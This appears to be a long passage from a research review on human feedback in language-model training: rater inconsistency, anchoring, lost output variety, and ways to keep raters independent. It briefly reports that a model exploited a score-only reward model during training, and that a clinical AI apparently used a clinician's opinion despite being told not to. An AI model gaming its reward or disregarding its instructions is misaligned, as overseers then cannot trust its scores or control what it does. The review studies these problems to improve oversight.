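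When graders change their criteria, their earlier grades go out of date. Several participants realised they needed to go back and change theirs. Another participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. If a rater changes her criteria and can't revisit her earlier grades, the data will contain grades based on two different standards. The participants graded real model outputs, as raters do, but for at most 40 minutes and to build checks rather than to train a model.

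Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs. If they are right, a developer who replaces the model may need to revise the rubric too.

### Labels without a settled opinion

Sometimes a rater has no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used in RLHF are not settled preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including work from 1964 in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People with no view often answer anyway to be cooperative, or they may form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

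In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model replies on a 100-point scale, when the same person rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person saw the same exchange three times, in which the user said "Hello" and the model offered to help, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person had no real preference, while the second may have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the next.

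The researchers found that inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, whereas random inconsistency would mostly average out. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half scored them about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

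That figure shows how much the labels depend on who supplies them, but not that removing the inconsistent raters made the labels better. Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured consistency, since a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore select for severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Also, the PluriHarms raters judged users' prompts rather than model answers, so the 18.6% may not apply to ordinary grading.

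### Judging answers together or alone

A rater's opinion can also depend on whether she sees one answer or two, because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. An answer that meets 9 of the 19 criteria for helping the neighbour may seem thorough until she reads one that meets 15, whereas bad spelling is obvious either way. Raters therefore give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation when they compare answers side by side than when they score them one at a time.

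The psychologist Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

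Ghafouri and colleagues cite a related finding from 1971, in which people chose one of two options but rated the other higher. A developer who switches from scores to comparisons may therefore change what the model learns, even with the same raters and answers. The close match between scores and comparisons in Wang and colleagues' data doesn't rule this out, because their raters judged both answers in each pair.

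Seeing two answers helps graders notice missing content if only one of the answers leaves it out. It can also draw attention to differences that shouldn't matter, as it did for the language models that Tripathi and colleagues tested as judges.

Showing raters a second answer doesn't do much to solve the problem of factual errors, either. In Hosking's experiments, raters saw two texts for the same request at once and scored each separately, and factual errors still had little effect on the scores. If two answers give different compression rates, a rater can tell that at least one is wrong, but she still has to know the right rate or look it up.

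## Whether seeing a model's answer limits the alternatives people think of

A rater can pick the better of two answers without thinking of a third, but other tasks require people to think of alternatives. A person who scores a single answer has to judge how much better it could be, and a person who writes a criticism, a correction or a rubric has to supply whatever the model left out. In the case of the unconscious neighbour, the model might have left out advice to put the phone on speaker so the emergency dispatcher can count out the compressions. Some kinds of answer may enter the training data only if a person thinks of them, and reading the model's answer first could make them harder to think of.

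### Fixation, cueing and mental set

Seeing an example can limit the ideas people come up with. In experiments published in 1991, Jansson and Smith asked designers to work alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some designers also saw pictures of existing solutions with deliberate flaws. They tended to repeat features of those solutions, including ones that contradicted the brief, even when they were told not to. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation and defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" (quoted in *Studying design fixation with a computer based task*). Professional background may matter, since mechanical engineers fixated on the examples in a later repeat of the experiment but industrial designers did not.

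Seeing some items from a set can also make the rest harder to recall, an effect called part-list cueing. In a 1968 study by Norman Slamecka, people learned a list of words and then tried to recall it. Those who saw part of the list again as a reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who saw none of it. One explanation is that the words they saw keep coming to mind in place of the others. A rater who has just read four steps for handling an emergency may similarly struggle to remember a fifth that she knows well.

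The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-measuring puzzles. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure out 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After people had solved several puzzles that needed this method, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Most used the long method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is enough. People who hadn't practised the long method usually found the short one.

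Fixation would lead a rater to repeat the model's approach in her own correction, part-list cueing would make her forget something she knows, and the Einstellung effect would stop her looking for a better answer once she had one that works. But none of the experiments on these effects involved judging text, and Luchins's participants had used the long method themselves several times, whereas a rater only reads the model's answer.

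### Topic lists by policy experts

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing a model's list of topics changes which topics experts find. Four policy experts listed the topics discussed in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked from the transcripts alone. The other two also received 22 topics that GPT-4 had found, with the relevant paragraphs already labelled.

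| | Without GPT-4's list | With GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Topics each expert found | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics the two experts had in common | 8 | 6 |
| Topics in their merged list | 27 | 12 |

The experts with GPT-4's list mostly grouped or deleted its topics instead of adding their own. They questioned its broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them as they worked. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list had missed five of these entirely: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, academia, and policing and surveillance. Most of the five took up little of the interviews, but the experts argued firmly for keeping policing and surveillance.

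Comparing 27 topics with 12 overstates the narrowing. Before merging their lists, the experts with GPT-4's help had 20 different topics (14 + 12, minus 6 shared), and they cut eight of them in discussion. A single expert who found 21 topics accounts for most of the remaining difference. Each expert also worked on an assigned interview, and some interviews may have covered more topics than others. The five missing topics are better evidence of narrowing, because they show what people could have overlooked if they had only edited the model's list.

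Listing topics is more like writing a rubric after reading the model's attempt than like choosing between two answers. When the same experts later assigned topics to paragraphs, they moved towards GPT-4's labels, as Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

### Better ideas, less variety

AI help often improves each person's work while making different people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this with short stories, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025). *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from many such experiments. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people working alone, but the variety of their ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower. The estimate for variety comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 people, and its uncertainty range is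 0.40 to 1.33.

The loss of variety seems to depend on whether the person or the model comes up with the idea. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. The third group wrote their own metaphors, then saw five GPT-4o suggestions for the short explanation that went with each one. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject, so higher scores mean less variety.

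| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI metaphors first | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own metaphor, then AI explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Seeing AI metaphors first made writers' metaphors more alike. Writers who came up with their own metaphor showed no detectable loss of variety in their metaphors, although their explanations became more alike. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because these writers never saw any AI metaphors. *Timing Matters* (2025), which looks at when writers get help from a model, recommends that they come up with their own ideas first.

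Individual writers would have had trouble noticing the loss. Raters who didn't know how each metaphor was written scored those from the AI-first group 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for aptness and quality of explanation. Native speakers' metaphors also gained about 5 points for novelty and surprise. A developer who reviews rubrics one at a time could similarly find each one good and not notice that they all use the same criteria.

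People can also have fewer ideas of their own when they use AI. *Inkspire* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed a chatbot's avatar. Those who used an AI image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used an image search engine or no aid.

Examples from other people can have a similar effect. In *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*, participants averaged 36 ideas when they didn't see anyone else's and 30 when they did. But when the researchers made participants worry about being judged, the averages fell to 20 and 22, and the difference was no longer detectable. Raters whose work goes to a reviewer may be more like the worried participants. If so, worrying about the review could limit their ideas more than seeing examples does.

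### When examples widen a search

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that AI examples can increase variety. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre. For each object, participants ranked six example ideas by creativity, then wrote one of their own. Some saw only earlier participants' ideas, while others saw a mixture of those and ChatGPT's.

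When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, participants' own ideas differed more from one another than when all the examples came from people. The effect was 0.26 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Including only a few ChatGPT ideas had little or no effect, and participants' ideas did not become more creative in either case. Holzner and colleagues' estimate for variety does not include this experiment.

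Dong and Yakura's control group saw no examples, whereas the control group in this experiment saw six human ones. Because each participant's idea became an example for later participants, ideas in the groups with only human examples gradually converged. Ideas from ChatGPT interrupted this convergence. AI examples therefore seem to narrow the range of ideas when they all come from one model and people would otherwise have seen no examples, and to widen it when they add something new to a group whose members have been copying one another.

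Raters usually see two answers from the same model or close variants of it, which is more like Dong and Yakura's AI-first condition. But Ashkinaze and colleagues had people judge examples before writing, much as a rater might before writing a correction. Everyone in that experiment ranked the examples, so it can't show whether judging ideas has a different effect from just reading them.

No study seems to have randomly assigned people to write or grade answers and then asked both groups for alternatives. A good study would include a third group that reads the model's answers without grading them, to separate the effect of grading from the effect of reading. It would also measure the quality of the alternatives, since people could list more of them without listing more good ones.

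A model can also give people good ideas they wouldn't have had. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from people and GPT-4 for products that college students could buy for under $50. Customers said how likely they were to buy each product. By that measure, GPT-4's ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. A rater who sees two such ideas may well learn from them.

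But GPT-4's ideas were less varied as a set than people's. Newer models produced more variety, but still less than people did. Combining ideas from several companies' models brought variety close to the human level, as did prompting a model with different personas or design constraints. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 also covered much more of the range of human ideas, though the models still rarely produced some kinds of ideas that people thought of. Someone who sees only two answers gets little of this added variety.

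The way a tool presents ideas also matters. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people examined more distinct ideas with HAICo, a tool that lays out varied options on cards with small pictures, than with ChatGPT. One participant said that in ChatGPT the ideas were "kind of lost in the text". The study compared two AI tools, so it doesn't show that HAICo is better than thinking alone.

How people use suggestions may matter more than which tool supplies them. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) compared an auto-complete system with an assistant that asked questions. Among its 29 participants, active engagement had a much larger effect on the number of new ideas than the choice of assistant. Some people used even dull or off-topic suggestions to broaden their view of the problem. Two participants instead treated the assistant's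 questions as suggestions for their next sentence. Raters who only click on A or B have little reason to develop their own ideas, but having to write a criticism might give them a reason to.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters may also limit the alternatives that later raters see, because their grades shape the model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people systematically prefer typical text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like what is familiar and believe what is easy to read.

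They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, one with no fine-tuning, assigns to its text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness score. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. An answer's chance of getting the higher score was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when its typicality relative to the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

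The evidence comes from human grades of model answers, so it is very close to the grading used in training. It shows that raters favour typical text, but they may be right to do so, because clear writing is both easier to predict and more helpful than muddled writing. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or completeness.

A model used as a rater can show the preference too. In a further test, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models gave the higher probability to the winning answer in 52–56% of human comparisons of summaries and 58–60% of comparisons in a dataset labelled by GPT-4, where chance would be 50%. Replacing human raters with a model might therefore not reduce the bias.

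A small preference for typical text can have a large effect after training. Suppose the reward model learns

R(x, y) = V(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

where V is the true value of answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. In the idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/λ) × e^(V(x, y)/λ)

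where λ is again the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and only the exponent on the first changes their relative frequencies.

Suppose a model produces two equally good jokes about coffee, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is zero, training doesn't change this split. If α is four times λ, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the exponent is 5 and the more common joke's share rises to 88%. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula, because they measured average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

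*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty itself makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. The arithmetic supports this. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally common before training, the fitted reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With a λ of 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Both explanations can be true, because raters' tastes can determine which answer the model favors while the training method determines how strongly it favors that answer.

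### How much variety training removes

Language models give less varied answers after further training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of about 300 prompts from four successive versions of OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. The answers became less varied after each of three training stages, which were supervised fine-tuning, then training on comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

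Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the cause in a newer model family, Olmo 3. They compared two versions, one trained to reason at length before answering and one that answers directly. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, across 15 kinds of task. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

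| Training stage | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Training on comparisons (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

In both versions, the largest loss of variety came from imitating written answers, not from comparisons. This doesn't show that human demonstrations reduce variety that much, because the reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and a model that closely imitates two others can't be expected to match the variety of thousands of people. The preference data were also largely machine-made, so the results show how much variety a modern training process can remove, but not how much of that loss human graders cause.

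Some of the lost variety is an improvement, because it comes from the model no longer giving wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions and 38% on a programming test. On story prompts, the number of effectively different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a model acting as judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Most users want one good story, so they may gain more from the higher quality than they lose from the reduced variety.

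Raters may not notice the loss of variety, because the trained models' answers became more similar in meaning while their word choice stayed as varied as before or became more varied. Two answers could therefore be worded differently but give the same advice.

Training doesn't seem to erase the other answers altogether. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of one at a time, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. But a rater shown two ordinary samples doesn't see these alternatives.

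### Could the narrowing feed on itself?

These effects could form a loop. Raters prefer familiar answers, and training on their grades makes the model's answers more alike. The next raters then see fewer alternatives and may come to see the usual answer as the only sensible one. Their grades would push the model further in the same direction. For example, Meta collected new comparisons on each version of Llama 2, so one round of grading could affect what raters saw in the next.

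A rough calculation shows how much less they might see. If a model gives n kinds of answer equally often, two samples differ in kind with probability

1 − 1/n

Across Karouzos and colleagues' tasks, the effective number of different answers per prompt fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. A rater comparing two answers would then see two different kinds 44% of the time, down from 71%, so more than half of the pairs would offer no real alternative.

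The evidence for the rest of the loop is uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured raters' preference for typical text, but not how much of that preference is a mistake. Several teams have measured how much variety models lose in training, but mostly in models trained on machine-generated data. Nobody seems to have followed the whole loop through successive rounds of training, or measured whether raters who see more uniform answers think of fewer alternatives or judge unusual answers more harshly.

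There is also some evidence against a runaway loop. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied product ideas than older ones, whereas an unchecked loop would reduce variety. Developers changed much else between those models, so a loop could still be operating if other changes outweighed its effect.

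## Ways of organising the work that keep human judgment independent

A person who grades a model's answer has to read it, but the developer can control what else she sees and when. It can hide a suggested grade until she has chosen her own, or ask someone else to answer the prompt without reading any model's answer. Most tests of such arrangements involve people who get an AI's advice about a case, so they are better evidence about suggested grades than about the influence of the answer itself.

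### Judging before the machine's verdict appears

The simplest arrangement, meant to prevent anchoring, is to record the rater's judgment before showing her the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried it with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output from the start, while the other eight saw it only after entering provisional diagnoses.

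Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. With so few radiologists, that gap could be chance (p = 0.07). The effect of the triangle itself is clearer. As the AI's confidence in a finding crossed 60%, the reporting rate jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output from the start and by 11 points among those who judged first. The second group hardly changed their diagnoses after seeing the triangles, so most of their 11 points probably reflect real differences between the X-rays. The triangle would then account for roughly 13 of the first group's 24 points.

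Both groups spent about 190 seconds per dog, so judging first took no longer. It didn't improve overall accuracy (90%, compared with 91%), because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, radiologists who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

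Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the ones it contradicted. In a clinic, changing so few would waste a good tool. This matters less for training data, because the developer has both sets of judgments and can combine them later.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think, one of which was having them judge first. The study showed 199 crowdworkers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

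When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced one of the three obstacles and 49% for those with no AI. The obstacles therefore restored a little less than half of the lost accuracy. They also cut the share of workers who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, though on the full decision, which included choosing a substitute, the drop from 30% to 26% could be chance. These figures pool all three obstacles, so they don't show how well answering first works by itself. They also cover only final answers. Workers who had to answer first gave their initial answers without any AI, so a developer who keeps those answers has an unaided judgment even if the workers later change them.

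*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* gives a good reason to keep people's answers from both before and after they see AI advice. Participants judged whether two faces matched, and in one version they saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their answer. They switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. These figures imply that the advice raised their accuracy from 89% to 96% on the items where the AI was right but lowered it from 74% to 62% on the items where it was wrong.

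Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment with trainee teachers that supports judging before seeing the advice, but warns that people may cling to their first answer when the advice is right. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some research, forcing people to think first made automation bias worse.

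The benefit of seeing the evidence before an AI's answer may not last once people work without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw an AI's answer before the evidence, and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of the original 552 participants judged new claims without AI. Those who had practised with the evidence first did no better, and the estimated difference slightly favoured the other group. The AI's answers were always correct during practice, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing the evidence first protects people from wrong ones.

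The closest working example is *WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled short sentences for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet, and saw a model's labels only afterwards. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. There was no comparison group, so the effect of hiding the labels is unknown. A model could also still have influenced the annotators' judgments through the criteria, because GPT-4o had helped experts refine the annotation guidelines.

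The human's opinion can also influence the model's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of clinicians working with an AI, researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the clinician's opinion. The transcripts suggest that it used the clinician's opinion anyway. A developer who wants two independent grades should keep the rater's grade out of the model's input, since an instruction to ignore it may not work.

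### Listing what an answer needs before reading it

Grading an answer before seeing a suggested grade protects a rater from the suggestion, but the answer itself can still influence her. To reduce that influence, the developer can first show her only the prompt and ask her to list what a good answer must contain. If the prompt is about helping an unconscious neighbour, for example, she might list using a defibrillator. She then reads the answer and marks each item as present or absent. This mainly helps her notice missing content. The list also records her standards before the model's answer could change them.

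The best evidence for such lists comes from automated graders. Fox and colleagues found that graders caught more omissions from clinical notes when they first listed the facts in the transcript. The list accounted for only about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from giving a separate yes-or-no verdict on each fact. If people work the same way, a rater who writes a list and then gives one overall score will miss much of the benefit.

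A useful list must also mark which items are essential. When two models graded the importance of the same clinical details without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18, barely above chance. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and the details also differed between the two tests.

Fox and colleagues did not test people with these lists, and no one else seems to have tested whether people grade better if they list criteria before reading. The closest human evidence is the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues had students check solutions to word problems. All three interactive formats put a summary of the problem's key facts beside the solution. Students using any of them judged more solutions correctly than those who read plain text, and were slightly faster. But the formats also added colour-coding and other changes, so the summary may explain little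 of the improvement. The summary's facts also came from the question, whereas a rater has to recall first aid knowledge.

If a list takes a minute to write, it roughly doubles the time needed to compare two short summaries. Sharing one list among several raters saves time, but any gaps in the list then affect all of them. Two people writing lists separately would miss fewer criteria between them. If each has a 60% chance of thinking of the defibrillator, at least one of them will list it 84% of the time. Raters should still be able to add criteria after reading, because some are hard to anticipate. The form could record these additions so that the developer can check whether the model's answers are changing the raters' standards.

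### Asking for edits or written criticism

A rater who has to say what is wrong with an answer has to read it first, and the developer learns much more from her reasons than from a score. But if only rejections need a reason, the requirement can give raters an incentive to approve bad answers. People checking greenhouse gas figures accepted more wrong ones when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Asking for a sentence of explanation with every grade, including approvals, removes that incentive.

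Written criticism is only useful if it can be used in training. In the summarisation experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a model revised each summary after reading a contractor's criticism of it. The revision fixed the most important fault 50% of the time, or 57% when a model picked the best of five revisions. Without the criticism, the model fixed that fault 31% of the time. Summaries that people wrote themselves avoided it 74% of the time, and took little longer to write than the criticism.

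Newer work makes fuller use of written criticism by training the reward model on it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert criticise and score a sample of a model's outputs. A weaker model learned to reproduce those judgments and then served as the reward model. As the main model changed, the expert criticised fresh outputs, and the reward model learned from those criticisms too.

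For comparison, Ye and Benton also had the expert score every output during training. On short stories, their method achieved about 80% of the improvement this produced, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments. On plans for AI safety experiments, with a stronger model, it achieved all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Without the written part, when the reward model for stories learned from scores alone, the main model began to exploit it within 200 training steps, and the reward rose while the expert's opinion of the stories fell.

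Turning the criticism into a rubric worked much less well. It achieved about 35% of the possible improvement on both tasks, and a grader with no expert help did just as well on the research plans.

The "expert" in these experiments was a Claude model, so the results show what training can do with good criticism but not whether people would supply it. A human expert might write less or start repeating herself after hundreds of judgments. Even the story run that used the fewest expert judgments began with 3,000. Scheurer's contractors took about three minutes to criticise a two-sentence summary. At that pace, 3,000 judgments would take 152 hours, and judging 1,000-word stories would take longer.

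### Giving raters a model's critique

A second model can criticise the answer before a person grades it. This helps when a rater lacks knowledge or attention, and OpenAI's labellers found 50% more flaws with such critiques. But a critique also gives the rater another anchor, and the rater may stop looking for faults it doesn't mention. In the breast-screening experiment, readers detected far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

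Search results and quotations helped Google DeepMind's fact-checkers without misleading them, but the AI's reasoning and verdict sometimes led them to the wrong conclusion. A critique that quotes a first aid manual is therefore probably safer than one that says the answer is dangerous. Critiques may be least useful when an answer leaves something out, because omissions are hard for automated graders to detect.

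Whether the rater should see the critique before or after judging depends on how willing she is to change her mind. Suppose she finds 40% of faults by herself and the critique mentions 60% of them. If she reads the critique first, she confirms 85% of the faults it mentions but relaxes and finds only 25% of the others. Altogether she catches

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 61%

If she judges first, she catches 40% unaided. The critique then mentions 60% of the faults she missed, and she accepts a share v of those, for a total of

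0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × v

The two orders are equally good when v is about 58%. The participants who matched faces accepted correct contradictions at almost exactly that rate. The radiologists changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, and at that rate judging first would catch 42% of the faults.

A panel of raters has less to gain from a critique than a single rater does. In a made-up example, five people who work unaided and miss faults independently would together find 92% of the faults. If all five read the critique first, they would find 90%, because they would all look less carefully for the faults it doesn't mention. Real raters often miss the same faults, so the example overstates how well an unaided panel would do. Still, it suggests giving critiques to only some members of a panel.

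### Hidden test items, workload caps and rotation

The arrangements so far assume that raters are trying. To check that they are, a developer can mix in items whose answers it already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items should have a clear right answer and look like the others. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred of them. To find candidates with little effort, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of these pairs.

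In a test with 90 crowdworkers, hidden items of this kind distinguished accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as an instruction to select the first option. Detecting guessing also takes much less data with hidden items than with ordinary comparisons. If careful raters get 95% of hidden items right, a rater who guesses on a fifth of them will get 86% right. Detecting her at three standard errors takes about 130 hidden items, compared with about 900 ordinary comparisons.

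If a reward model chooses the test items and favours long answers, many of the "right" answers will be long, and raters who want a bonus will learn to agree with the model. Liu and Cai's team suggest having experts screen the candidate items. The developer could also make its own items by taking a good answer, deleting the advice to call an ambulance and pairing the two versions. The right choice is then certain, and the item tests whether raters notice missing content.

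Faulty test items may also keep raters alert when real faults are rare. If 1% of ordinary answers are faulty, and test items make up a tenth of the queue with half of them faulty, then about 6% of the answers a rater sees are faulty.

Some preferences have no right answer to test against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether a rater agrees with her own ratings of the same items instead of with an expert's. This catches guessing, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent. They also analyse bonuses based on n checked items. The developer's loss from not observing quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the bonus is proportional to measured quality, and in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if it is all-or-nothing. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the loss to a quarter with the proportional bonus and to about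 42% with the all-or-nothing one.

Workload caps and rotation have much less evidence behind them. Breaks help in laboratory studies of attention, but no one seems to have compared different limits on raters' hours. With a cap of two hours a day instead of six, the developer has to recruit and train three times as many raters for the same output, though the total hours of grading stay the same. Shuffling the order of items separately for each rater costs almost nothing. It stops the same answers from always coming last, as the work of students with surnames late in the alphabet did at the American university, but it doesn't make raters less tired.

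### Answers from people who have seen no model output

None of these arrangements reliably reveals something that every model answer leaves out and no rater thinks of. A mixed scheme is meant to catch such omissions. The developer sends a random sample of the prompts that raters are grading to writers who see no model output, and someone else checks each human answer against the model's answers for important differences. If writers keep telling people to put the phone on speaker and the model never does, the developer has found an omission that comparing model answers with each other could not show.

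Scheurer's contractors took 61.5 seconds for a comparison and 195.5 seconds to write a summary, so each independent answer costs about 3.2 comparisons. Suppose every prompt gets one comparison and a share f of prompts also gets an independent answer. With T seconds of work, the developer can cover

T / (61.5 + 195.5f)

prompts. The table shows what 100 hours buy. The last column assumes a gap that affects one prompt in 100, which the model never fills and half of all writers would fill. It gives the chance that at least one independent answer fills it.

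| Prompts with an independent answer | Comparisons | Independent answers | Increase in random error of comparisons | Chance of revealing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,854 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 2% | 5,504 | 110 | 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 5,051 | 253 | 8% | 72% |
| 10% | 4,442 | 444 | 15% | 89% |
| 20% | 3,579 | 716 | 28% | 97% |

Under these assumptions, a share of 5–10% seems worthwhile. It increases random error only modestly, and collecting more comparisons would never reveal the gap.

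The table leaves out the time needed to check the human answers. If a check takes as long as a written criticism, each independent answer takes as much time as about 6.1 comparisons instead of 3.2. At a 10% share, 100 hours would then produce about 363 independent answers and give an 84% chance of revealing the gap. Someone new to a post would probably also be slower than Scheurer's writers. The ratio could be higher still for longer work. A specialist who needs 40 minutes to write an answer and five to compare two could make eight comparisons in the time it takes to write one answer. Asking her only for a list of essential points would take less time.

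At least part of the sample should be random. Duolingo chose about two disagreements between people and the model for every agreement, which is an efficient way to find ambiguous cases. But when people and the model both miss something, their answers don't differ over it, so a sample of disagreements would tend to miss the gaps this scheme is meant to find.

Independent answers won't always be better than the model's. Other doctors rated the Indian eye doctors' unaided answers less accurate and less complete than the edited drafts. When a human answer differs from the model's, the developer therefore has a reason to investigate but shouldn't assume the human answer is right.

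Keeping the writers independent may be the hardest part. Some crowdworkers used a language model even after researchers had asked them not to. Rotating people between grading and writing would help them keep their skills, but someone who has just graded a hundred model answers may write much as the model does. The developer could keep a separate group of writers for the sample, or have people write their answers before they start grading.
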